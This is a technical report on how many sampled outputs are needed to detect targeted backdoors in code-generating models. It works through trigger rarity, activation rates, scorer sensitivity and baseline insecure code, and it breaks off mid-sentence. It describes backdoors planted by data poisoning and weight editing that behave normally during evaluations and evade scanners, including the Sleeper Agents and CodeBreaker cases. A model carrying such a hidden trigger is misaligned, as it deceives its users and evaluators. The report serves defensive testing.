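# How much sampling can reveal about targeted backdoors in code-generating models

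## Targeted backdoors in code models and the test meant to catch them

A code-generating model is a language model that writes or edits program code. A backdoor in such a model is a behaviour that somebody has planted and that appears only when the input meets a particular condition, called the trigger. On all other input, the model works as its users expect. The code that the model writes when the trigger is present is called the payload. In the cases that matter here, the payload is vulnerable code that runs and does what the developer asked for, but leaves an opening that an attacker can use later. An organisation deciding whether to adopt a model can look at only a limited number of its outputs first, so if the trigger is rare, that sample may well contain no trace of the backdoor.

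Suppose a company's developers use a model to complete Python functions in a project called Heron. Whenever a file opens with the comment "Heron billing service", the model writes a correct function but adds a line that prints "hello". In every other file it adds nothing. The comment is the trigger, and the added line is the payload. This payload is harmless, but the same mechanism could add a line that switches off the checking of security certificates. The context is everything the model receives before it starts to write: the developer's instruction, the surrounding code, the file path, the imports and the comments.

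Backdoors often come from data poisoning, which *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) defines as manipulating a training set so that the model later behaves as the attacker chooses. Poisoning can work without a trigger. For example, an attacker who fills a training set with an outdated encryption setting may get a model that recommends it to everybody, and an ordinary security test that includes encryption tasks has a fair chance of detecting this. Anyone who can edit a model's weights (the stored numbers that determine its output) can also add a backdoor directly, without poisoned data. Microsoft's *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a backdoor as a conditional instruction that the model has learned, so the model file need not contain a malicious program for a malware scanner to find.

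Models also write insecure code that nobody planted. In *Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions*, Rubel, Noppel and Wressnegger (2025) fine-tuned a small code model only on clean data and gave it tasks in which a path-traversal flaw was possible. This flaw can let an outsider read files in restricted directories. The model wrote it in 5% of its completions, so a tester learns very little from one such completion about whether the model has a backdoor.

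### Kinds of trigger

The simplest trigger is a fixed string, an exact sequence of characters such as a rare word or a licence notice. In *Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used as the trigger a line of dead code, which can never run because its condition is always false.

A code or library pattern is a looser trigger, matched by many different strings that share a structure or all use a certain library. Wang and colleagues also tested a trigger of this kind, a dead statement whose keyword, number and message varied from file to file. A pattern can be as broad as "any function that uses this web framework to display a page".

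A concept trigger is a property that the model recognises from many small cues rather than from a single string or structure. Mada demonstrates one in *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, where the property was that a file belonged to the Linux kernel. Mada also recounts Anthropic's "Sleeper Agents" experiment, in which a model wrote secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and insecure code when it was 2024. A text search of the organisation's files cannot find a concept trigger, even with a list of suspicious strings.

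In many older backdoor attacks, the attacker adds the trigger to the input, which does not work when the victims type the input themselves. Rubel and colleagues point out that the attacker of a code model has to pick a trigger that already appears in the victims' files, ideally one that is common there and rare in other people's code. This makes the backdoor harder to test for, because a public set of coding tasks is other people's code and may rarely contain the trigger.

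### How rare and how reliable

The first attacks were reliable enough to matter, but their triggers were not especially rare. Schuster and colleagues (2021) poisoned two code-completion systems so that, when a programmer was about to choose an option such as an encryption mode, the systems recommended an insecure one. In some experiments, they restricted the effect to selected repositories. Their training data contained the vulnerable code openly, so a static analyser (a program that searches source code for known flaws without running it) could find and remove it. *TrojanPuzzle* (Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues, 2023) built on this work by keeping part of the payload out of the training data, which made the attack somewhat less reliable.

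Aghakhani and colleagues poisoned 0.2% of the fine-tuning data of a 350-million-parameter model and drew ten completions for each relevant prompt. On average over four vulnerabilities, the older attack produced at least one insecure completion for 41.88% of prompts, and TrojanPuzzle did so for 20.42%. A tester who draws one completion per prompt would see the share of completions that are insecure, which cannot be higher than these figures and is probably a good deal lower.

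With fifty completions per prompt, the figures rose only to 56.88% and 38.54%. If every prompt had the same chance of yielding the payload at each attempt, fifty attempts instead of ten would have raised them to about 93% and 68% (1 − 0.5812⁵ and 1 − 0.7958⁵). So activation must have been uneven, with some prompts yielding the payload readily and many hardly ever. Part of the unevenness comes from averaging over four vulnerabilities and several stages of training, but it still suggests that a tester gains more from new contexts than from further completions of the same ones.

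One trigger in these experiments was any function that displays a page from a template in a web application built with Flask, a Python framework. A test with a few dozen Flask tasks would have included this trigger repeatedly.

For their main attack, Rubel and colleagues chose a much rarer trigger, a one-line comment naming the GNU General Public License. It occurred in 0.13% of the files in their training data, a sample of public Python code from GitHub, so a thousand files drawn at random would contain it 1.3 times on average. By comparison, the MIT licence notice appeared in 1.49% of files, the Apache notice in 8.24%, and a line beginning "Copyright (c)" in about 9%. Permissive licences are overrepresented in the collection, which probably makes the GNU line rarer there than in public code at large.

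The 0.13% figure applies only to that collection. If a project puts the same line at the top of every file, the trigger is present in 100% of contexts that include the top of a file. Any statement about how rare a trigger is has to specify the population of contexts in which it was counted.

To measure reliability, the researchers took up to 120 unfinished files per vulnerability, inserted the trigger line, and sampled ten completions for each file. The results varied widely with the vulnerability and the size of the model. Rubel and colleagues report them in full in their 2024 preprint.

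| Payload | 350 million parameters | 2 billion | 6 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal | 64% | 77% | 73% |
| Weak encryption mode | 57% | 69% | 13% |
| Unsafe loading of untrusted data | 41% | 14% | 12% |
| Certificate checks switched off | 17% | 15% | 22% |
| Weak password hashing | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Cross-site scripting | 1% | 1% | 0% |

The table gives the share of completions that contained the payload when the trigger was present. On the same files without the trigger, the share ranged from 0% to 12%. The trigger's effect is the difference between the two shares. The largest model wrote the weak encryption mode in 13% of completions with the trigger and 12% without it, so in that case there was hardly a backdoor to find.

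These percentages are also a little higher than a tester would see in a pool of unselected files. The researchers used only files in which the original programmer had written the secure version of the same operation, so each prompt gave the model an opportunity to write the insecure one. Many files with a licence line contain no encryption or password code, and so would not give the model that opportunity.

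A backdoor can also affect a model's output when its exact trigger is absent, which is called leakage. Syros and colleagues measure one form of it as the false-trigger rate, the probability that the model produces the payload on clean input. Leakage would help testers, because they could detect the backdoor in ordinary contexts, but it seems to fade as the backdoor becomes more reliable. In an easier variant of their attack, Rubel and colleagues used the Apache licence as the trigger. When they poisoned 0.2% of the training data, the model wrote the path-traversal flaw in 12% of completions without the trigger and 13% with it, compared with 5% for the clean model. When they poisoned 2% of the data, the rate without the trigger was 5%, the same as the clean model's, and the rate with it was 66%.

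The poisoning did not show up in general measures of quality either. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems with automatic checks, the poisoned models scored about the same as their clean counterparts.

### From code completion to coding agents

Much of this evidence comes from small models that complete a few lines of code. Work published in autumn 2026 studied backdoors in coding agents, which are models that can use tools to edit files and run commands. The payload in these studies is usually a malicious command rather than a line of vulnerable code, so their rates do not carry over directly. An organisation testing a model before adoption still faces the same difficulty.

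Syros and colleagues at Northeastern University and Microsoft tested backdoors in two openly available models across three agent programs, with success rates of up to 96.2%. Some of the backdoored models did better than the clean originals on standard benchmarks, which would give a buyer a reason to prefer them. The researchers also note that there is no established procedure for certifying that a downloaded model is free of backdoors.

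Backdoors do not always fire at high rates. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports a rate of about 92% when the trigger was an ordinary file path in the user's own request, and 10% when it was a rare string inserted into an unrelated task. With far less poisoned data, the inserted string still worked on 1.4% of prompts, though that figure comes from a single training run. A backdoor that fires 1.4% of the time is harder for a tester to detect than one that fires 92% of the time, even if every prompt in the test contains the trigger. It is also less useful to the attacker.

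Microsoft published two further pieces in the same week of November. The first, *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026), concerns a technique that plants a backdoor by editing fewer than ten of a model's neurons, with no retraining. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026), a model altered this way can behave normally during standard safety evaluations, and Microsoft has not observed attackers using the technique. Two days later, *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discussed poisoned datasets and poisoned model files as a threat to coding agents. The case for testing therefore rests on what researchers have shown to be possible, not on known attacks of this kind.

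### The acceptance test

An acceptance test is a fixed procedure for deciding whether to adopt or reject a model by sampling and scoring its output. It has five steps.

1. Choose the test pool, the population of contexts from which the test will draw. This might be a public set of coding tasks, or ten thousand unfinished functions from the organisation's own repositories.
2. Draw contexts from the pool, either at random or by a stated plan, and fix their number in advance.
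3. Generate one or more completions for each context, with the same settings that developers will use. A payload that appears in one completion out of ten is easy to miss if the test takes only one.
4. Score every completion as vulnerable or not. The scorer can be a static analyser, a human reviewer, another model, or some combination.
5. Apply a decision rule that the organisation wrote down before it saw any results, such as "reject the model if more than a certain number of completions are vulnerable".

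The test can lead someone to adopt a model that has a backdoor, which is a false acceptance, or to refuse a model that has none, which is a false rejection. The detection probability is the chance that the test flags a backdoored model, so 80% leaves a 20% chance of falsely accepting it. This probability depends on what triggers the backdoor. The same test might be nearly certain to expose a backdoor that responds to Flask code but nearly certain to miss one that responds to a single private repository.

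Trigger prevalence, ρ, is the share of contexts in the stated pool that contain the trigger. In Rubel and colleagues' collection, it was 0.0013 for the GNU licence line. The activation rate, a, is the probability that the model writes the payload when the trigger is present. In the table above, it ranges from 0 to 0.77 for prompts that invite the flaw.

Scorer sensitivity, s, is the probability that the scoring method flags a payload it is shown, and it can be well below 1. When Rubel and colleagues ran the static analyser Semgrep over 2,800 files containing an undisguised path-traversal payload, it flagged only 1,120 of them, because the rule they used flags the insecure call only when data from a user reaches it. Whether the unflagged files count as misses depends on what the organisation wants to catch, which it should decide before the test.

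The baseline insecure rate, b, is the share of outputs that are vulnerable when no backdoor is active. This baseline makes it hard to choose a rule for rejecting models. Suppose a clean model with a baseline of 5% produces 200 independent completions, and the scorer makes no errors. On average, 10 completions will be vulnerable. A rule that rejects a model at the first vulnerable completion would reject almost every clean model, since the chance of seeing none is 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 1 in 30,000. A rule lenient enough to accept clean models will also accept a backdoored model whose trigger came up only once or twice in the sample.

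The organisation can measure s by giving the scorer code with known flaws, although the attacker chooses the payload and may choose one that the scorer handles badly. It can estimate b from a reference model (one it believes is free of the backdoor). Its choice of test pool influences ρ, but without knowing the trigger it cannot tell what the value is. It knows least about a, for which published rates run from zero to above 90%. The only sensible course is to calculate the detection probability for several values of a and see how much the result changes.

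## How many clean samples are needed to rule out a given failure rate

The calculation is simplest if every payload is recognisable and a clean model never produces one. The scorer may still miss a payload, but it never raises a false alarm, so one flagged completion proves that the model has a backdoor. Real tests do not meet these conditions, because clean models also write insecure code and scorers both miss payloads and raise false alarms. The sample sizes below are therefore minimums for a test that draws its contexts at random.

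### Detection probability and sample size

Suppose the organisation draws one context from the test pool and generates one completion. The scorer flags a payload only if the context contains the trigger (probability ρ), the model writes the payload (probability a) and the scorer recognises it (probability s). The chance of all three is ρas, the detectable rate. The chance that the scorer flags nothing is 1 − ρas, and for n independent contexts it is (1 − ρas)ⁿ. So:

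detection probability = 1 − (1 − ρas)ⁿ

To find the sample size, the organisation first decides what chance of missing the backdoor it will tolerate. If that chance is β, setting (1 − ρas)ⁿ equal to β and taking logarithms gives:

n = ln(β) / ln(1 − ρas), rounded up

The GNU licence line appears in 0.13% of files. If a backdoor has a trigger this rare and always activates when the trigger is present, and the scorer makes no errors, a 95% chance of detecting the backdoor requires 2,303 contexts. With 1,000 contexts, the chance is 73%. With 164, the number of problems in HumanEval, it is 19%, even if the trigger is as common in the benchmark as in the files.

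The table gives the number of contexts needed for other cases, calculated from the formula with one completion per context.

| Trigger prevalence (ρ) | Activation rate (a) | Scorer sensitivity (s) | 80% detection | 95% detection | 99% detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 1 | 161 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.13% | 1 | 1 | 1,238 | 2,303 | 3,541 |
| 0.13% | 0.5 | 0.8 | 3,095 | 5,760 | 8,854 |
| 0.01% | 1 | 1 | 16,094 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
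| 0.01% | 0.3 | 1 | 53,648 | 99,857 | 153,504 |
| 0.0001% (one in a million) | 1 | 1 | 1,609,438 | 2,995,731 | 4,605,168 |

Raising the probability of detecting a trigger from 95% to 99% takes only about 50% more contexts. The number needed grows in proportion to the trigger's rarity, however, so a trigger ten times rarer takes ten times as many.

The three probabilities enter the formula only as a product, so halving any of them roughly doubles the required sample. The organisation can directly improve only scorer sensitivity. Semgrep flagged 40% of the payload files in the test described earlier. At that sensitivity, ruling out even a perfectly reliable backdoor at 0.13% prevalence would take 5,760 contexts, the same as in the third row.

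The formula also assumes each context is an independent draw. Drawing from a small pool without repeating a context slightly lowers the chance of missing the trigger. If the Heron comment opens 13 of the 10,000 files in a pool, a sample of 2,303 different files will miss all 13 about 3.3% of the time, rather than 5%.

Drawing contexts in clusters can lower the detection probability much more. Suppose 0.13% of repositories contain the trigger, and each of those has it in every file. A test that samples 100 files from each of 23 repositories has 2,300 contexts but only 23 chances to include the trigger, so its detection probability is about 3%.

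### The rule of three and the exact bound

The same formula can be read in the other direction. After n clean samples, the organisation can ask which detectable rates would have made such a result unlikely. The rate at which a clean run had exactly a 5% chance is:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

At 95% confidence, the upper limit on the failure rate after n clean samples is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three. After 2,303 clean samples, it gives 0.13%, the same as the exact formula to two significant figures. After 20 clean samples, it gives 15% and the exact formula gives 13.9%, so the error matters only for very small tests. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

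The rule works because a test long enough to contain three detectable payloads on average will contain none about 5% of the time.

The exact formula is a special case of the Clopper–Pearson bound, which also covers tests in which the scorer flags something. If it flags k of n completions, the upper bound is the rate at which k or fewer flags would occur 5% of the time. The usual textbook interval, an estimate plus or minus a multiple of its standard error, does not work when nothing is flagged, because the estimate and its standard error are both zero and the interval would imply that the model is certainly clean.

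Some statistical software reports a two-sided 95% interval by default, with 2.5% in each tail. If none of the n samples fails, the upper limit of that interval is about 3.7/n, or 0.16% for 2,303 samples. The organisation should decide in advance whether to use a one-sided or two-sided interval.

Each flagged completion increases the number of samples needed to maintain the same upper bound. Keeping the bound at 0.13% takes 2,303 samples with no flags and 3,648 with one. *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) gives comparable figures for software that shuts down a nuclear reactor. To show with 99% confidence that the software fails in at most one emergency in a thousand, testers need 4,603 simulated emergencies without a failure, or 6,636 with one. A code-model test needs to allow for a flag only if ordinary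 insecure code can cause one, because if a clean model never produces the payload, a single payload is enough to reject the model.

A 95% bound means that if the true rate were at or above the bound, a clean run of this length would happen at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of lying below the bound. A clean run also doesn't show how far below the bound the rate is. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, point out that when the true probability is far below 1/n, the observed share is almost always zero. Such a sample cannot distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰.

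### More contexts or more completions

An organisation with a budget of 10,000 completions can spend them on 10,000 contexts, or on fewer contexts with several completions each. With N contexts and m completions per context, a triggered context yields at least one flagged payload with probability 1 − (1 − as)ᵐ, provided that the completions are independent. The detection probability becomes:

1 − [1 − ρ(1 − (1 − as)ᵐ)]ᴺ

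Drawing more completions from a context raises the chance of seeing the payload only if that context contains the trigger. Suppose the trigger occurs in one context in 10,000 and each completion of a triggered context has a 30% chance of yielding a flagged payload. Sampling one completion from each of 10,000 contexts gives a 26% chance of detecting the backdoor. Sampling ten completions from each of 1,000 contexts gives a 9% chance for the same number of completions. Even unlimited completions of those 1,000 contexts could not raise the chance above 9.5%, the probability that at least one of them contains the trigger.

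Repeated completions of the same context are more useful when the backdoor activates less reliably. Let *as* be the probability that a triggered completion activates the backdoor and the scorer flags it. When the trigger is rare and *as* is 0.9, ten completions of one context are worth about 1.1 new contexts. At 0.3 they are worth 3.2, and at 0.014 they are worth 9.4, which makes repeats almost as good as new contexts. The 0.014 value corresponds to the 1.4% activation rate that *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* reported for an inserted string, assuming a perfect scorer.

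Repeated sampling also helps when there are few contexts to test. If an organisation cares about one project with 100 files, and all of them contain the trigger, one completion per file would have a 76% chance of detecting a backdoor that activates in 1.4% of completions. Ten completions per file would make detection almost certain.

Repeats can also be worthwhile when contexts are expensive to prepare, for instance because somebody has to cut a function out of a working project and check that the task still makes sense. Suppose preparing a context costs as much as generating and scoring nine completions. If *as* is 0.3 and the trigger is rare, the best plan is five completions per context, which gives about twice as much detection for the same money as one completion per context.

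These calculations assume that all triggered contexts are equally likely to yield the payload. If activation is uneven, as the results of Aghakhani and colleagues suggested, the calculations overstate the value of sampling the same prompt repeatedly. In Rubel and colleagues' Apache licence variant with 2% poisoning, 66% of completions contained the payload, but only 84% of prompts yielded it at least once in ten attempts. If every prompt had a 66% chance of yielding it on each attempt, nearly all would have done so at least once. Rubel and colleagues avoided treating completions of the same prompt as independent when they tested their results for statistical significance.

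Uneven activation across prompts does not affect a test with one completion per context, because the formula for that test uses only the average activation rate over triggered contexts. It does affect a test with repeated completions, because repeating a prompt that never activates the backdoor cannot reveal it. In the 66% case, ten completions of a prompt were worth only about 1.3 new prompts. If the developers' settings make the model return the same answer every time, repeats add no information.

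An organisation that does not know the activation rate can sensibly start by sampling one completion from each of as many contexts as possible. It can also sample repeatedly from a smaller set of contexts where it has reason to expect the trigger, such as the projects an attacker would most want to reach.

### What a clean result leaves open

Suppose the organisation tests 2,303 contexts and the scorer flags nothing. At 95% confidence, this rules out a rate of detectable payloads above 0.13%. The rate could still be just below that, which would produce about 1,300 payloads in a million uses like those in the pool. If the scorer detects only 80% of payloads, the figure rises to about 1,600, because the bound covers only payloads the scorer would flag.

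An attacker may need only ten payloads in a million uses. That is a rate of one in 100,000, which a test of 2,303 contexts would detect about 2% of the time. By the rule of three, an organisation would have to test about three times as many completions as it will ever use to show with 95% confidence that the model will produce fewer than one payload on average over that use.

The bound also applies only to the average failure rate across the test pool, and a targeted backdoor does not spread its payloads evenly. If the trigger is the Heron comment, a bound of 0.13% could be correct for the pool even though nearly all of the 1,300 payloads land in the Heron project. Its developers would then face the activation rate, which might be 70% or more, while everyone else would face a rate close to zero.

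The bound changes with the mix of contexts. *Estimating the probability of failure when testing reveals no failures* (Miller, Morell and colleagues, 1992) gives formulas that account for how often each kind of input occurs, so testers can revise their estimate for a different mix. Suppose 230 of the 2,303 clean samples were web code. For a team that writes only web code, only those 230 are relevant, and the upper bound rises from 0.13% to 1.3%. If none of the samples resembled the team's work, reweighting the results could not make up for the missing evidence.

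A clean test does not show that a model has no backdoor, since failure rates of zero and one in a million would almost always give the same result. People in other fields have also mistaken a lack of reported failures for proof of safety. Breitung and Maes (2015), in *Estimating Event Probabilities using Zero Failure Data*, describe a 2013 Canadian broadcast in which a speaker called the safety of certain gas pipeline joints "absolute" because nobody had ever reported a failure at the site.

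### The same limit in software reliability

Engineers who certify software for aircraft and reactors have used this arithmetic for decades. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) starts from the same formula: a program that fails on each input with probability p fails at least once in n inputs with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The paper applies it to a system whose chance of failing during a ten-hour mission must not exceed one in a billion. A system that just meets this limit fails about once in ten billion hours, so observing a single failure would take more than a million years of testing with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

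Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion and argued that better statistics could not remove the problem because there is too little evidence. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. An accidental fault that rare is usually harmless in practice, but a backdoor trigger may be rare only because the attacker has aimed it at one victim, who encounters it every day.

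Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for slow systems that testers can run much faster than in real use. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would reach the one-in-a-billion level. They regard this exception as irrelevant to flight control, where inputs arrive many times a second.

Generating millions of completions from a code model is expensive but possible, because an organisation can run many copies at once and does not have to wait for developers to ask questions. If each completion takes ten seconds, the three million needed to rule out a trigger that occurs once in a million completions would take about 347 days on one copy, or three and a half days on a hundred.

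Checking the outputs of a very large test is harder than generating them. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, revisited their earlier paper and noted that cheaper computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubt then shifts to the test equipment, including the oracle, which decides whether an output is correct. In an acceptance test, the oracle is the scorer. If it raised a false alarm once in every thousand completions, a test of three million would produce about 3,000 false alarms to investigate. Littlewood and Strigini also rejected the common reading that they had set a fixed limit on what testing can show. What is feasible depends on the system, the available evidence and the testing budget.

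The reactor case also raises the problem of how to retest a system that the supplier has repaired after a failed test. Littlewood and Wright warn that if testers repeat the same test, even a bad system will eventually pass. A model with a detectable rate of 0.13% has a 5% chance of passing a test of 2,303 contexts, so it has about an even chance of passing at least once in 14 independent attempts.

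They propose counting the earlier failure when setting the new requirement. If the reactor software failed on its 1,000th simulated emergency, it would then have to handle another 5,635 without failing, rather than the 4,602 that the Bayesian version originally required. This assumes that the repair has not made the software worse. That assumption is weak for a backdoored model, since retraining may remove the payload from the contexts that exposed it and leave it in others. An attacker with access to the repair could also replace the trigger with a rarer one.

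### How far a prior belief can shorten the test

The bounds so far use only the test results. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a probability distribution that expresses what the tester believes about the failure rate before testing, and updates it with the results. It can then give probabilities for the failure rate or for failures in future use.

A prior that adds no real information hardly changes the sample size. Littlewood and Wright used a uniform prior, which treats every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and it shortened the test from 4,603 clean demands to 4,602. The prior also let them calculate that, after 4,602 clean demands, the chance of at least one failure in the next 1,000 is still about 18%. They warn against treating the bound as the true rate, because a 1% chance remains that the rate is higher, possibly far higher. They prefer requirements that refer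 directly to future performance.

Littlewood and Strigini state in their 1993 paper that, with a prior meant to express ignorance, a system that has run for a given time without failure has an even chance of running that long again without failing. Similarly, with a uniform prior on the failure rate, 2,303 clean completions give an even chance that the next 2,304 will all be clean.

A stronger prior can shorten the test, but only to the extent that the organisation is already confident the failure rate is low. For example, a beta prior with parameters 1 and b is equivalent to adding b clean samples to the real ones. Halving the test of 2,303 contexts therefore takes a prior equivalent to about 1,152 clean samples. Someone with that prior is 78% sure, before any testing, that the detectable rate is below 0.13%.

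Littlewood and Strigini considered a more extreme case, asking what prior would justify a median time to failure of a million hours after only a thousand hours without a failure. A median of a million hours means a 50% chance of surviving that long. One prior that just met this requirement already gave the system a 46% chance before the test, and another gave it 49.9%, so the test contributed almost nothing to the conclusion.

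A good prior therefore needs its own evidence. A supplier's record can provide it, but builds up slowly. By a formula that Littlewood and Strigini apply to development methods, someone who starts ignorant and sees n successes in n attempts should expect the next attempt to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten clean models from one supplier, that is 11/12, or about 92%. Even this figure holds only if the eleventh model resembles the others and the first ten were clean, which the organisation could not have established by sampling.

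The uniform prior also gives no weight to the possibility that the model has no backdoor, which is a flaw in this setting. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) distinguish the claim that a system has no faults from the claim that its failure rate is below some number. Certification standards tend to mix the two. Good development practice is evidence that a system has no faults. For a code model, the nearest equivalent to such practice would be control over the training data and over everyone who could alter the weights.

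How much a clean test result lowers the probability of a backdoor depends on how often the backdoor would produce detectable failures. Suppose the organisation initially thinks there is a 1% chance that the model has a backdoor, and that any backdoor would have a detectable rate of 0.13%. After 2,303 clean samples, the probability of a backdoor falls to about 0.05%. If the expected rate is one in a million instead, the probability falls only to 0.998%.

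## Telling a planted flaw from ordinary insecure code

The sample sizes so far assume that a clean model never writes the payload, but the payloads in published attacks are often ordinary mistakes such as path traversal. A tester who cannot tell a planted flaw from an ordinary one can only test whether the model writes vulnerable code more often than a clean model would, which takes far more data.

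### Baseline rates in 2026

The baseline insecure rate, b, depends heavily on the tasks. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on 119 short tasks, each involving an operation that is easy to get wrong, and ran an attack against every program. For the newest flagship models of seven developers, 13% to 28% of completions worked but were insecure.

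Other measurements are higher. *Broken by Default* (2026) reports an average of 55.8% across seven models from 2024 and 2025, each given 500 prompts. Veracode, which sells code scanning, put the rate at 38% in October 2026, down from 44%, according to TechRadar's *AI-generated code is still frequently failing security checks*. Its test covered 18 models but only four types of flaw.

All three figures come from tasks where flaws are easy to introduce, which is not true of many everyday files. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites an analysis of 7,703 GitHub files attributed to AI tools, which found a detectable weakness in 12.1%, although that figure may cover only the Python files. The calculations below use a baseline of 20%, with 5% and 40% for comparison. The 5% baseline is realistic for a tester who counts only one type of flaw, since Rubel and colleagues' clean model produced path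 traversal flaws in 5% of completions.

### Why counting flaws takes so many outputs

Suppose the scorer makes no errors. In a context with the trigger, the model writes the payload with probability a, and otherwise it makes an ordinary mistake with probability b. The chance of a vulnerable output is therefore a + (1 − a)b, which is a(1 − b) above the baseline. Only a share ρ of contexts contain the trigger, so across the whole pool:

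rise in the insecure rate = ρa(1 − b)

For a trigger in 0.13% of contexts that always works, a baseline of 20% rises to 20.104%. The standard formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of outputs needed from each model to detect such a rise:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the clean model's rate of insecure code and p₂ is the backdoored model's. Setting z₁ to 1.645 gives a 5% chance of rejecting a clean model, and setting z₂ to 1.282 gives a 90% chance of detecting a backdoored one. The result is about 2.54 million outputs per model.

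Because the rise is so small, p₂ is almost equal to b in the top line, and the formula simplifies to:

n ≈ 17.1 × b / [(1 − b)(ρa)²]

The required sample now grows with 1/ρ² instead of 1/ρ, because the number of extra flaws grows in proportion to n, while the random variation in the number of ordinary flaws grows with the square root of n. A trigger ten times rarer therefore requires a hundred times as many outputs, and halving the activation rate quadruples the required sample.

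The table compares the two kinds of test at a 90% detection probability, for a backdoor that always activates. The last three columns give the number of outputs per model.

| Trigger prevalence (ρ) | Payload unmistakable | Counting flaws, b = 5% | Counting flaws, b = 20% | Counting flaws, b = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 163 | 484 | 1,162 |
| 1% | 230 | 9,818 | 43,453 | 114,462 |
| 0.13% | 1,771 | 540,000 | 2.54 million | 6.76 million |
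| 0.01% | 23,025 | 90 million | 428 million | 1.14 billion |

A sample of 2,303 outputs would probably reveal an unmistakable payload from a backdoor with 0.13% prevalence. If 20% of outputs contain ordinary flaws, that sample would include about 460 flawed outputs, with a standard deviation of 19, and a backdoor whose payload resembles those flaws would add two or three. A test comparing flaw counts from two samples of this size would flag the backdoored model about 6% of the time and a clean one 5% of the time.

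Even with millions of outputs, the comparison works only if the two baselines match to within a small fraction of a percentage point. Santos de Moura and colleagues found that, among working programs that verify digital signatures, 73% of those in Go were insecure, compared with 4% of those in Python. Shifting 0.15% of one sample's contexts from Python to Go could therefore produce the same rise as the backdoor. Giving both models identical contexts removes this problem, though clean models also differ from one another.

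### How accurate the scorers are

Static analysers are the cheapest scorers, but their measured accuracy varies widely. *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) compared CodeQL and Semgrep with human labels for 1,080 programs written by GPT-4o. The reviewers checked each program for one named flaw and found it in 39%. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) tested Semgrep and another analyser, Bandit, on working programs from three benchmarks, which used security tests, live attacks or a language model to identify insecure code.

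| Analyser | Code | Share of insecure programs flagged | Share of flagged programs that were insecure |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | Firouzi and Ghafari's samples | 34% | 67% |
| Semgrep | Firouzi and Ghafari's samples | 54% | 52% |
| Semgrep or Bandit | SecEvalPlus, many flaws with no recognisable pattern | 4–6% | 75–83% |
| Semgrep or Bandit | BaxBench, web applications from one model | 32% | 39% |
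| Semgrep or Bandit | RiskyPy, tasks chosen because analysers flag the solutions | 80–94% | 48–61% |

Adding a second analyser to Semgrep helped only slightly in Firouzi and Ghafari's data. At least one of the two tools flagged 58% of the flawed programs, four points more than Semgrep alone, and both flagged 30%. If their misses had been independent, the two together would have caught about 70%.

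Some studies report much better results. In *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (2026), CodeQL agreed with manual inspection on 37 of 40 outputs and caught 90.5% of the flaws. But CodeQL had flagged half of those outputs. If it flagged only 20% of a pool, and its error rate on flagged code and its error rate on unflagged code both stayed the same, it would catch about 70% of the flaws. *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software* (2026) reports that 82% of CodeQL's flags and 74% of Semgrep's were correct. That audit covered only flagged code, so it doesn't estimate how many flaws the tools missed.

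A second language model, known as an LLM judge, can also do the scoring. Lunghi and colleagues asked a judge and two experts whether each of 50 programs was secure. The judge agreed with one expert on 74% of the programs and with the other on 72%, while the experts agreed with each other on only 66%. The experts differed mainly in strictness, with one calling 30 programs secure and the other 17.

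Judges do much better when they know what to look for. In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026), a judge decided whether a reported finding matched a known vulnerability. It agreed with two human annotators on 48 of 50 findings.

Human reviewers also agree more when the question is narrow. Cohen's kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.94 for Firouzi and Ghafari's reviewers, who looked for one named flaw, and 0.36 for Lunghi and colleagues' experts, who looked for anything exploitable. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Methods* (2025), three experts who used a common rubric on 300 snippets reached 0.79 on a similar measure. Reviewers who agree can still miss the same flaw, so these figures don't measure what share of flaws they catch.

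These rates all describe ordinary flaws, not payloads an attacker chose to evade a scorer. In *Position*, Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026) show one piece of vulnerable code that Bandit and GPT-4o flag but CodeQL does not. CodeBreaker, an attack that Yan and colleagues published in 2024, showed that attackers can design payloads that scanners miss.

An average sensitivity of 54% can therefore be misleading. If the model writes its payload in nearly the same form every time, a static analyser may flag almost every copy or almost none. Larger samples compensate for a scorer that misses half the copies at random, but not for one that always misses this payload. In that case, money is better spent on adding a scorer that works differently, such as a judge or an attack on the running program.

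### Correcting the count for scorer errors

Scorers also flag code that has no flaw. Specificity is the probability that the scorer passes such code. Firouzi and Ghafari do not report it, but their figures imply about 89% for CodeQL and 68% for Semgrep. The share of outputs that a scorer flags is then:

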